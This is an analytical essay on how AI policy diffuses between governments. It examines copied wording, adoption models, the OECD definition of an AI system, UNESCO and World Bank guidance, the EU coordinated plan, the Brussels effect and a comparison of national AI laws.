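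Less distinctive phrases are weak evidence of copying. Germany's strategy of November 2018 used the slogan "AI made in Germany", and a month later the European Commission presented a coordinated plan called "Made in Europe". The timing doesn't show that the Commission copied Germany, because "made in" followed by a place name is an old marketing formula that either could have used without the other.

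### The limits of "first seen"

Publication dates can rule out some explanations. For example, the African strategies that came out before the African Union's can't have copied its published text. But publication dates are a poor guide to when people wrote or read something. The EU's ethics guidelines came out only a month before the OECD's principles. An international organisation could hardly draft and approve principles in a month, so both groups must have been drafting at the same time, and they may have seen each other's drafts.

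The Australian tracker shows how much remains uncertain even with daily records. The APS AI Tracker sorts the 175 passages that agencies share in their AI statements by how much it can tell about their order:

- For 81 passages (46 percent), the tracker recorded the first agency adding the passage and others following later.
- For 53 (30 percent), the first agency already had the passage when tracking began, and others added it later. The tracker can put the later agencies in order but cannot tell where the first one got the passage.
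- For 41 (23 percent), several agencies share the earliest date, usually because all of them already had the passage on the first day. Their order is unknown.

These gaps exist mainly because the tracker started nine months after the requirement to publish statements took effect. Agencies were drawing on each other's wording during those months.

Even the 81 best-documented passages do not prove who copied whom. The first agency may have taken its wording from an agency outside the tracker, or from a draft that circulated privately. Two agencies may also have adopted the same passage from the Digital Transformation Agency's template a month apart, which would look the same in the record as the second copying the first.

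National strategies are harder to put in chronological order, because researchers often record only the year of publication. Among the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 358 of the 2,701 possible pairs date from the same year, including 153 pairs from 2019. Even when the years differ, the later strategy may have influenced the earlier one. A strategy published in January 2020 was mostly written in 2019, when its drafters could have met or shared drafts with the people writing a 2019 strategy.

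### Models of adoption

Another approach is to ask whether a government becomes more likely to adopt a strategy once similar countries have done so. Researchers study this with event-history models. The data contain one row for each country in each year until it adopts its first strategy, and then the country drops out. Starting from 2017, Canada would have one row and Kenya, whose strategy dates from 2025, would have nine. A simple model is

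log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a*ₜ + *b* × *peers* + *c* × *member* + *d* × *income*

Here *h* is the chance that a country without a strategy adopts one in a given year, *peers* is the share of similar countries that already have one, and *member* is 1 if the country belongs to a body such as the OECD and 0 otherwise. Fitting the model to the data gives estimates of *b*, *c* and *d*. The term *a*ₜ takes a different value each year, so that the effect of a worldwide shock, such as the release of ChatGPT, is not attributed to peers.

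Suppose the estimate of *b* is 0.7. A country with a 6 percent chance of adopting a strategy when none of its peers has one would then have an 11 percent chance when all of them do, if nothing else changed.

Adoption counts alone are not enough to detect this influence. Based on Faveri and Bhasin's total of 205 states, the share of states without a strategy that adopted one in an average year was about 6.6 percent from 2017 to 2020, 6.3 percent in 2021 and 2022, and 7.1 percent from 2023 to 2025. If governments were following each other, the rate should have risen as more of them adopted strategies, but it barely changed. Perhaps peers had little influence, or perhaps their influence was real but the countries still without a strategy were increasingly those with few officials to write one. An event-history model could separate these explanations if it included a good measure of administrative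 capacity.

The interpretation also depends on which countries count as peers. A response to trade rivals suggests competition, while a response to countries that share a language looks more like learning or emulation. But countries with close ties tend to be alike in ways that are hard to measure. Two neighbours may adopt strategies in successive years because both have growing software industries, and unless the model accounts for those industries, it will attribute the second adoption to the first.

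OECD membership has a similar problem, because rich democracies are more likely both to belong and to have the staff to write a strategy. An official request, such as the EU's call for its members to write strategies, is easier to interpret. Bucher and colleagues report that the deadline was mid-2019. Several members missed it, but a jump in adoptions among EU members that year, without a similar jump in comparable countries outside the EU, would be good evidence that the request had an effect.

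The dates when governments published AI strategies don't show whether they copied the content. A government can publish a strategy because the EU asked for one and still write all of it itself. To study content, researchers could track when a specific commitment, such as explainable AI, first appears in each government's policy. They would need to observe each government's policy repeatedly, but most governments have published only one or two strategies.

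No one appears to have published an event-history study of national AI strategies. *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, is examining how AI policies spread between countries and how the characteristics of the policies and the adopting countries affect that spread.

### Inside the drafting committees

The people who write a strategy may know where its ideas came from. One of the three researchers behind the study that quotes Norway's strategy took part in three national committees working on AI strategies over six months. The team also interviewed three policy experts who had helped write or publicise several strategies. Their main material was 22 strategies published between September 2017 and February 2020 by 21 countries, mostly EU members but also including Norway and Iceland.

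Bucher and colleagues found that strategies try to persuade people through emotion by attaching social values to AI, connecting it to national identity, and combining fear with hope to make action seem urgent. Belgium's strategy, for example, promises that AI will give people more time for family and creativity, then warns that the country risks falling behind.

The interviews suggest that some of this language came from domestic politics. One adviser recalled a country whose president had "imposed the rhetoric". The same adviser described a fear in one country of missing the "4th industrial revolution" and a wish in another to become a regional centre of innovation. Leaders with similar ambitions could produce similar slogans without copying each other. But "fourth industrial revolution" was already an international catchphrase, popularised by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic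 Forum, so governments could have borrowed the phrase even if they had their own reasons for the policy.

The strategies also show that drafters were watching other countries. Finland's strategy describes Europe as lagging behind the United States and China, and Iceland's claims that the country is level with its Nordic neighbours. Governments have to pay attention to each other before they can learn, emulate or compete, but attention alone does not show that they copied anything.

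The study does not establish how much the committees borrowed. Bucher and colleagues used the observations and interviews as background and to check their reading of the texts, not to test for copying. They also left out the names of the countries that interviewees discussed, so readers cannot compare the interviews with the strategies. Three committees and three interviews are also a small sample of how governments write AI policy.

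Where nobody observed the drafting, lists of contributors can give some idea of who was involved. In the American school guidance, 22 documents name their contributors. Memon and colleagues found that 21 of these cite a non-profit group, but only seven credit one as a contributor. In most of these states, then, such groups seem to have influenced the guidance through documents rather than by helping to write it, unless some of their help went uncredited.

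Influence may also leave no shared wording. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (2021), a study of the Nordic countries, concludes that the European Commission influenced national AI policies by shaping how officials saw the issue. The policies each country then adopted varied with the capacity of its public bodies. A drafter who had absorbed the Commission's view of the problem could write an original text and sincerely deny copying anything.

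Drafters' memories are unreliable, and they may have reasons to exaggerate their originality or their loyalty to international standards. Dated drafts would be better evidence. If Sudria's first draft promised independent audits before its officials had seen Norland's strategy, and a later draft adopted Norland's wording for the same promise, then Sudria borrowed only the wording. If the promise first appeared after a meeting with Norland's officials, Sudria probably borrowed the commitment itself, even if the final text shared no phrases with Norland's.

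## Wording from the OECD, UNESCO and the World Bank

Two governments can end up with similar strategies without reading each other's, because international organisations supply both with the same material. Some of it is text that governments have formally approved, such as the OECD AI Principles. International organisations also provide surveys, databases of examples, assessments and handbooks, and development agencies pay experts to assist the drafters. Drafters can copy exact wording from approved text, but they are more likely to take headings and topics from the other sources, and a search for text reuse would miss those.

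### The OECD AI Principles and the G20

In 2018, the OECD assembled more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of member governments used their work to write a draft, which it approved in mid-March 2019. The OECD's Council adopted the final text on 22 May.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains ten principles. Five are values for everyone who builds or uses AI, such as transparency and accountability. The other five are recommendations that governments invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt policies and regulations, prepare workers, and cooperate with other countries. These recommendations correspond to most of the chapters of a typical national AI strategy.

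The OECD expects governments that adhere to its recommendations to do their best to carry them out, although the recommendations are not legally binding. All 38 OECD members had adhered to the AI recommendation by the end of 2023, along with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. In May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

The OECD's text spread further in June 2019, when G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles that the OECD describes as "drawn from" its own. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had adhered to the OECD's version by the end of 2023. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the G20 principles have no legal force either. But they let an Indian official use the OECD's wording while citing a group India belongs to.

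Eight of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded date from 2017 or 2018, so they cannot have drawn on the published OECD Principles. They may instead have influenced the Principles, because the OECD studied existing national AI initiatives before it drafted its text. Canada funded AI research two years before the OECD recommended doing so. The Principles are therefore only one of many possible sources for research funding commitments in later strategies.

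A report that the OECD (2024) prepared for its Council offers better evidence. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Turkey reported that their national AI strategies draw on the Principles, and Denmark and Ireland had used them in guidance for public bodies. These statements are some evidence of influence, since a government should know what it used. But the governments were answering the organisation to which they had promised their best efforts to implement the Principles, so they had a reason to report using them. Some gave no example of having spread the Principles at home.

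The same report mapped national strategies to the Principles and found "significant commonalities", because most strategies focus on goals such as inclusive growth and building human capacity. This shows very little, because almost any government that hopes to get richer from AI and says everyone should benefit will match "inclusive growth", whether or not its drafters have heard of the OECD.

Governments also told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such general values into practical measures. This difficulty would be expected if the Principles led countries to agree on values but differ in how they apply them.

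### The definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best-documented case of borrowed text. The 2019 Recommendation included one version, which the OECD replaced on 8 November 2023. A month later, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with a very similar definition. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, used nearly the same words in the AI convention it adopted on 17 May 2024.

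| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What it does with input | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
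| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" instead of "can influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
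| Adaptiveness (changing after release) | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

The OECD says it added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It says it added implicit objectives because nobody directly programs the goals of a system like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text. It also replaced "real" with "physical", on the grounds that virtual environments are real too.

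*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, quotes the convention's definition, which repeats the OECD's main sentence with one word changed. The EU AI Act's definition is 51 words long and shares an unbroken run of 30 words with the OECD's. Coincidence cannot explain a match of that length, and *Recital 12*, part of the Act's introductory text, calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", partly to promote international convergence.

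As the row on autonomy shows, the OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" in 2023, while the EU kept it. The OECD removed the phrase because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time. Since the EU kept it, the AI Act's definition must descend partly from the 2019 version. The OECD's report to its Council leaves this out and says only that the AI Act adopted the updated definition.

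The OECD also seems to have taken some wording from the EU. In June 2023, five months before the OECD's revision, the European Parliament approved a draft of the AI Act that already referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD says that the word "physical" brought its text into line with other international processes, and that it saw the revision as a timely chance to align with the EU and Japan. Most likely, the Parliament started from the OECD's 2019 text and changed it, the OECD adopted some of those changes and added its own, and the EU then adopted most of the result.

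The OECD compiles a list of institutions that cite its work. A comment in that list describes the AI Act's definition as "formally derived" from the Recommendation, but the EU statement quoted beside it refers only to alignment.

Small differences in a definition can matter in law. The OECD's definition leaves autonomy out of its main sentence and mentions it only in a second sentence about how systems differ. In the AI Act, autonomy is part of the test for whether something is an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat it as a separate element. A program designed to act only under a person's direct control might therefore fit the OECD's main sentence but fall outside the EU's law. The guidelines also refer readers to the OECD's explanatory memorandum for an overview of an AI system's life cycle,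 so the OECD has some influence on how officials read the law as well as on what it says.

The definition has spread well beyond these two texts. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They traced most of the official definitions to a few sources, chiefly a standard AI textbook and the OECD's 2019 work. Relying on the same sources has made definitions more alike but also spread the OECD's ambiguities, especially about where an AI model ends and an AI system begins.

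The boundary between a model and a system can decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system they had built around the model rather than the model itself. The AI Act also gives model providers and system providers separate duties, so countries that copy the OECD's definition may also copy its problem with this boundary.

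A shared definition of AI settles which products a rule covers but not what the rule requires. The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) states that the definition leaves regulatory choices to each jurisdiction. A text can also use the shared definition without having any legal effect. As of March 2026, none of the convention's signatories had ratified it, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

### The 2024 update and the policy observatory

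In May 2024, the OECD revised its AI Principles. The new version covers misinformation and deliberate misuse, and calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm. It also mentions environmental sustainability and urges governments to make their rules work together.

The change to the second principle's heading is the most useful one for dating borrowed text. The heading used to be "human-centred values and fairness", but it now begins with "respect for the rule of law" and also names privacy. The first principle, on inclusive growth, kept its heading, so that heading's wording alone doesn't show which version a drafter used.

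Updating the OECD AI Principles can also make national strategies less alike for a while. Most strategies came out before the May 2024 update, so any that borrowed from the Principles used the earlier wording. Strategies that borrow from them now will use the updated wording, and the difference will last until governments revise the older strategies.

Between revisions, the OECD keeps in touch with governments mainly through its AI Policy Observatory, a website it launched in February 2020. Twice a year, it invites an official in each participating country to report new policies through a structured survey. An OECD committee is formally responsible for reporting to the Council on how the Recommendation is being implemented, but it depends on what governments send in. The database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024 and now holds 2,297 from more than 80.

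Drafters can look for ideas in the observatory. The OECD's 2023 review of the initiatives gave examples for each of the ten principles so that policymakers could learn from one another. But the survey may also make policies look more alike than they are, because governments may report quite different measures under the same heading. Researchers who compare the database entries instead of the policies may therefore find agreement that comes partly from the survey's format.

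### The 2026 index and toolkit

The OECD now also scores countries. According to a European Central Bank speech of March 2026, which the OECD quotes in its list of citations, the OECD.AI Index assesses how far countries have implemented the Recommendation and gives each component a score between 0 and 1. An index can encourage diffusion through competition in a way that a text cannot, because a minister who sees a neighbour with a higher score may adopt whatever policy would close the gap. The index is too new for anyone to know whether this happens.

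The OECD took a different approach with its AI Policy Toolkit, also released in 2026. Governments answer questions about their existing policies, and the toolkit shows them what is missing and finds examples from other countries. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* explains that officials in workshops and interviews did not want a compliance audit or a ranking. The designers therefore organised the questions around six practical "pillars" (governance, research and investment, computing and energy, data, adoption, and skills) instead of the Principles.

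Officials also told the designers that matching their national plans to the Principles was fairly easy and that they needed more help working out what to do. This could mean that the plans already follow the Principles or, equally, that the Principles are broad enough to fit almost any plan.

The OECD (2026) has published the questionnaire as a worksheet with 85 questions. Some concern policies that nearly every strategy already includes, such as research funding. Others are much more specific, such as whether a country has a public register of government AI systems, a way to report AI incidents, safeguards for AI agents that act with greater autonomy, or a way to identify AI systems that could threaten national security.

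The OECD describes these questions as factual and non-prescriptive. But the toolkit also produces a prioritised list of areas "requiring further action", and a government that answers "no" 30 times is likely to read its results as a to-do list. If many governments act on their results, the toolkit could spread specific measures as well as general values, which the Principles have struggled to do.

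The toolkit's search function could also make neighbouring countries' AI policies more alike. It shows examples from the user's own United Nations regional group first, so an official in Zambia would see African policies before European ones, although users can switch to a global view. Governments submit the examples voluntarily, and the OECD does not check whether the policies worked, so a government that adopted one on this basis would be emulating a neighbour rather than learning from evidence.

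### What UNESCO and the World Bank ask drafters to include

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by consensus in November 2021. It covers many more countries than the OECD's recommendation, though each country decides for itself whether to apply it. It also has more extensive provisions on social questions, with chapters on gender, culture, the environment, education and health alongside familiar values such as fairness and transparency. It recommends that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems and that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

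UNESCO offers a readiness assessment to help governments apply the Recommendation. A local team answers questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. The assessment can shape a strategy before drafting begins by identifying the country's problems. If the questions cover women's participation in AI and the answers show that it is low, the drafters have a reason to include a section on it. Comparing these reports with later strategies would show how often governments followed the recommendations, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

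The World Bank gives the most direct help with drafting. Its handbook for policymakers, *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), divides the work into seven stages, from setting up a task force to launching and adjusting the strategy. It provides sample terms of reference for the task force, a guide to interviews and workshops, and a communications plan. These templates mostly concern the process, so a government could use all of them and still write the whole strategy in its own words.

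The handbook would influence content mainly through its "building blocks". The foundations are connectivity, computing power, local data and skills. The other blocks are safeguards for responsible AI, support for start-ups and other innovators, and practical uses in fields such as farming, health and education. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also advise governments to base their approach on international texts, including those of the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, and to adapt them to local conditions. A drafter who follows this advice may take wording directly from the OECD because the World Bank recommended looking there.

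Yet World Bank staff drew the building blocks from national strategies, analysing more than 30 and picking out the most common areas of focus. If a new strategy in 2027 resembles the handbook, it will therefore also resemble many earlier strategies. The handbook can spread what most governments already do to those that have not yet written a strategy, but it cannot be the reason the earlier strategies were alike.

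Bjurman Bergman and Appaya do not assume that every country needs a national AI strategy, and they warn that no single model suits everyone. They also note that many governments rely on outside technical assistance because AI policy is new and takes a lot of resources. UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme, the World Bank, charities and foreign aid agencies offer this assistance, sometimes with money. A small ministry with two officials and a paid adviser will probably stick more closely to the adviser's usual outline than a large one would, so the adviser would influence the strategy even if nobody pressured the government.

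### Why national strategies rarely resemble UN texts

In Singh and colleagues' topic model, documents from international bodies other than the EU had little in common with national strategies, and those from UN bodies had little in common with each other. The main exception was the World Bank, which shared a prominent topic with Egypt, India, Mauritius, Qatar, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Singh and colleagues conclude from this that top-down influence from international organisations "is not apparent" in national plans.

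They also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that specialised agencies write about their own subjects. The World Health Organization writes about patients and medical devices, and the World Intellectual Property Organization writes about patents. No country would organise its whole AI strategy around either subject. But Singh and colleagues argue that this cannot fully explain the difference, because the UN Secretariat and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have tried to lead on AI in general, and their documents do not resemble national strategies either.

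This objection is reasonable, but the documents are a poor test of it. The UN text that Singh and colleagues mention is an advisory body's interim report, published in December 2023. At least three-quarters of the strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's sample had appeared by then, so those strategies could not have drawn on it. Some of the ITU's documents are about health, and it wrote many of those with the World Health Organization.

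Singh and colleagues merged all of each agency's documents into one, so UNESCO's other publications probably diluted its most relevant text, which was about ethics. UNESCO's main topic came out as journalism and the media. When the team analysed the UN texts separately from the national ones, a topic about fairness, inclusion and development became more prominent than the media topic.

A topic model would also have trouble detecting borrowed principles in a long strategy. Suppose Sudria copies the OECD's five values into two pages of a 100-page strategy and spends the other 98 on farms, schools and data centres. If the OECD's text were entirely about ethics, the Hellinger distance between the two would be √(1 − √0.02), or 0.93, on a scale where 1 means they have no topic in common. A search for shared phrases would find the two pages. The study also did not include the OECD's documents, so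 it could not have detected the OECD's influence, which is the best documented.

The World Bank's apparent success is also hard to interpret. The topic it shares with the six countries includes farmers, start-ups, transport and emerging markets, which a development bank and a developing country would both discuss even without any contact. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also among the richest countries in the world and do not depend on World Bank aid, so the Bank's usual means of influence cannot explain why they are in the group.

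The topic-model result therefore reflects the subjects of UN documents more than their influence. It is still evidence against the idea that governments take the overall shape of their strategies from the UN. To find out whether governments take particular commitments from the UN, researchers would have to check whether unusual ones, such as UNESCO's rejection of social scoring, became more common in national strategies after 2021.

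## The European Union as a model for strategies and laws

Unlike the OECD or UNESCO, the EU can pass binding laws and keep products out of a large market. It influences AI policy by two routes. Inside the EU, the Commission asks member governments to write AI strategies and suggests what should go in them. Outside it, companies and governments may follow EU rules because they want to sell to Europeans, or because EU law is a ready-made model. Evidence that one route works is only weak evidence that the other does.

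### The request for national strategies

In December 2018, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that five member states already had a strategy with its own budget: Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Commission encouraged the others to write one by mid-2019 and expected each strategy to outline investment levels and implementation measures. The annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), left governments wide discretion. They could add AI to another strategy instead, and the "exact form, contents and governance" were up to them.

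Most EU governments eventually adopted a national AI strategy, as the Commission had asked. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 24 of the 27 member states had one by December 2024, and the other three were writing theirs.

Many member states would probably have written a national AI strategy without the Commission's request. The annex names 12 more countries that were already drafting one, so 17 of the 28 members at the time had started before the request was published. Some may have started because of earlier EU discussions, since every member signed a declaration on AI cooperation in April 2018 and then worked on the plan with the Commission from June to November. But the governments also helped write the plan they later followed.

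Some countries that began drafting a strategy early were slow to finish it. Slovakia was on the 2018 list of countries drafting a strategy and was still drafting a dedicated one when the OECD did its study. Agence Europe's *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* reported in February 2019 that Ireland was likely to miss the deadline, and Ireland published its strategy in 2021.

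The plan's effect on what the strategies contain is harder to judge. Twenty-one governments told the OECD that they had considered it in some, most or all parts of their strategies, but a government could truthfully say this after checking one chapter against the plan. Governments also had a reason to sound cooperative, because the EU helped pay for the study and the OECD prepared it in close collaboration with the Commission. Even so, the study concludes that the content of national AI policies "remains largely driven by domestic agendas". Officials liked the plan's goals but wanted more practical guidance on reaching them, much the same complaint governments made about the OECD Principles.

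Funding is a better test, because the Commission had explicitly asked member states to commit money to their AI strategies. Six years later, member states had produced strategies, but only 12 of the 27 had a dedicated budget for them, and fewer than half had well-defined indicators for measuring progress. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, also found in 2024 that EU measures were not well coordinated with those of member states and that nobody was monitoring investment systematically.

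About half of the member states also told the OECD that generative AI had prompted them to revise their strategies. France added measures on generative AI in 2023, and Ireland promised in its 2024 update to study the technology's economic effects. Such revisions can make European strategies more alike even without EU involvement.

### The Commission's framing in the Nordic countries

The Nordic countries are a useful test of the Commission's influence because Denmark, Finland and Sweden belong to the EU while Norway and Iceland do not. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* examined all five using policy documents and interviews with officials.

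*Discursive framing and organizational venues* reports that key parts of the EU's language on AI appeared in Nordic public documents, including those of countries that the Commission has no power to instruct. It calls the method "policy framing", in which the Commission describes a problem in a way that makes certain responses seem natural. For example, if officials accept that Europe is falling behind in AI, more investment looks like the obvious answer. But the five countries differed in how far they adopted the framing and how they carried it out, depending on the capacity of their public bodies.

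In *There's a kind of overconfidence that AI will solve most things*, a sponsored article from the University of Agder about Frans af Malmborg's 2025 doctoral thesis, af Malmborg, one of the study's two researchers, goes further and says that most Nordic AI policy is copied from the EU and adapted to local conditions. In Sweden, that meant tying the policy to companies like Volvo and Ikea. Af Malmborg also read Swedish parliamentary debates from 2016 to 2022 and found almost no disagreement about whether the country needed more AI, though politicians gave different reasons, such as growth for a liberal and freeing up workers' time for an environmentalist.

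According to NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries*, Finland published its first strategy in October 2017, before the Commission published its own in April 2018, so it is too strong to say that Finland copied the Commission. Finland's text could have influenced the Commission's, or both could have drawn on a view of AI already common among European officials and companies. Af Malmborg makes a similar point about the EU itself, whose understanding of AI came from an optimistic story that "everyone seems to agree on". The Commission may therefore have spread and legitimised a framing that it did not invent. There is a better case that it influenced Norway and Iceland, whose strategies date from 2020 and 2021.

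### How the Brussels effect works

Outside Europe, the EU's influence is supposed to come from the "Brussels effect", a term that the legal scholar Anu Bradford made popular. Its best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which changed how companies handled data in other countries and inspired similar laws there. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* attributes the effect to the exceptional size of the EU's consumer market and the EU's reputation as a regulator.

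*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the AI Act was still a proposal, examines in detail how EU rules on AI could spread beyond the EU. It distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies offer products that comply with EU rules in places where no law requires it, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

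The *de facto* effect depends on a business decision. A company that has already built a compliant product for Europe can sell it everywhere or maintain a second version for other markets. Put simply, it will sell one version if

*F* > *n* × (*c* − *v*)

where *F* is the yearly cost of maintaining a second version, *n* is the number of customers outside the EU, *c* is what compliance costs per customer (including any loss of quality) and *v* is how much more those customers would pay for a compliant product.

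The Brussels effect should be stronger for rules on documentation and testing than for rules that take away something profitable. Suppose a company sells hiring software to 10,000 clients outside the EU, who would pay nothing extra for compliance, and keeping a separate version for them would cost €2 million a year. If EU rules add €100 per client in record-keeping, complying everywhere costs €1 million, so the company will sell the European version worldwide. If the rules instead require it to remove a feature worth €500 per client, complying everywhere costs €5 million, so the company will keep two versions.

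Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that make a *de facto* effect more likely:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies supply much of it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The EU is able to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- Making separate versions is expensive.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

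The EU's AI market is large enough to matter, but Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the strictest duties, those for high-risk systems, would cover only 5 to 15 percent of it. Market size also gives the EU less leverage over suppliers it cannot easily replace. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, points out that the EU depends far more on American digital services than the United States does on European ones.

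The AI Act is stricter on paper than most other AI laws. It sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, grade students or help to run power grids. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and, before selling a system, carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that it meets the rules. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which will create little pressure until they apply.

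The postponement is also evidence against the EU's regulatory capacity. Writing workable rules for AI was hard from the start. The Commission's 2021 proposal required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that Siegmann and Anderljung call nearly impossible for any dataset to meet. The final law requires this only "to the best extent possible". Companies also need technical standards that turn such phrases into tests they can run, and European standards bodies did not finish them before the original deadline.

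The remaining conditions vary by product. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost 6 to 10 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned estimated up to 17 percent. A hospital will probably still buy a diagnostic tool that costs 10 percent more. Medical devices are also expensive to redesign for each market, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected a *de facto* effect for them. They thought one was less likely for credit scoring, where products already differ by region, and for many government uses.

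Software is cheaper to vary by country than most physical goods. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate European versions. The formula predicts this response when a rule is expensive to follow and a second version is cheap to make.

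### What companies disclose

The most direct evidence of a *de facto* effect so far comes from company documents. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls the Brussels effect "not yet broad-based" but significant, and finds it where companies have the strongest market incentives to follow EU rules.

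The 47 percent is weaker evidence of the Act's influence outside the EU than it seems, because it depends on how many companies in the sample are from outside the EU. If 80 percent are, and 300 companies in all cite the Act, then 141 of about 2,378 companies outside the EU cite it (6 percent), compared with 159 of about 595 inside (27 percent). EU companies would then be more than four times as likely to cite it.

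A company can also cite a law without changing anything. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany has to follow the AI Act there, but that is an example of the Brussels effect only if the company also changes the version it sells in Ohio, which is impossible to tell from a count of citations.

### Which laws follow the AI Act?

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which an EU law can spread to other legal systems. Governments may adopt similar rules because they think the law is a good blueprint, or because they encounter it in international negotiations. Companies that already comply may want the same rules at home, so that local competitors face them too. The EU may also make benefits such as trade conditional on similar rules. They expected the AI Act to spread most among the EU's close trading partners.

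By one count, few countries have followed the EU's model. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, singles out Peru, which has two AI laws modelled on the EU's but, according to analysts, lacks the means to oversee them. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

South Korea and Vietnam also have general AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence on 1 March 2026. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote the technology. China regulates AI through narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling. US federal policy is based on executive orders and the 2025 Action Plan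 rather than a general AI law.

| | What counts as high risk | Duties before release | Transparency to users | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in regulated products | Conformity assessment, risk management, data checks, technical records (postponed) | Disclose chatbots; mark AI-generated content | For breaking high-risk duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
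| South Korea | "High-impact" AI in listed fields, such as health, hiring and loans | Check whether the system is high-impact; plan for risks and human oversight; try to obtain certification | Tell users about high-impact and generative AI; label its output | Up to 30 million won (under €20,000) |
| Vietnam | Systems that could significantly harm life, health, rights or national security | Classify the system, notify the government and assess conformity | Disclose AI interactions; mark AI-generated content | Administrative or criminal, with details left to other rules |
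| Brazil (bill) | Listed uses, with a banned "excessive risk" tier above them | Impact assessment, testing and records | Disclose AI use; explain high-risk decisions and let people contest them | Up to 2% of revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation |
| Japan | No such category | None | No specific duty | None; the government can investigate and advise |
| China | No general category; stricter rules for services that can sway or mobilise the public | Security assessment and registration of algorithms for those services | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content | Fines under cybersecurity, data and privacy laws; suspension of service |
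| US (federal) | "High-impact" AI, but only when federal agencies use it | Agencies must test and assess their own high-impact systems | No general duty | No AI-specific fines for companies; older laws still apply |

Brazil's bill and Vietnam's law borrow the EU's categories and many of its duties. Vietnam's use of conformity assessment is a strong sign of this borrowing, because the term comes from product-safety law and is not an obvious choice for regulating software from scratch. But Vietnam's law adds national security to the harms that make a system high-risk, and Brazil's bill gives people affected by AI decisions more explicit rights than the AI Act does.

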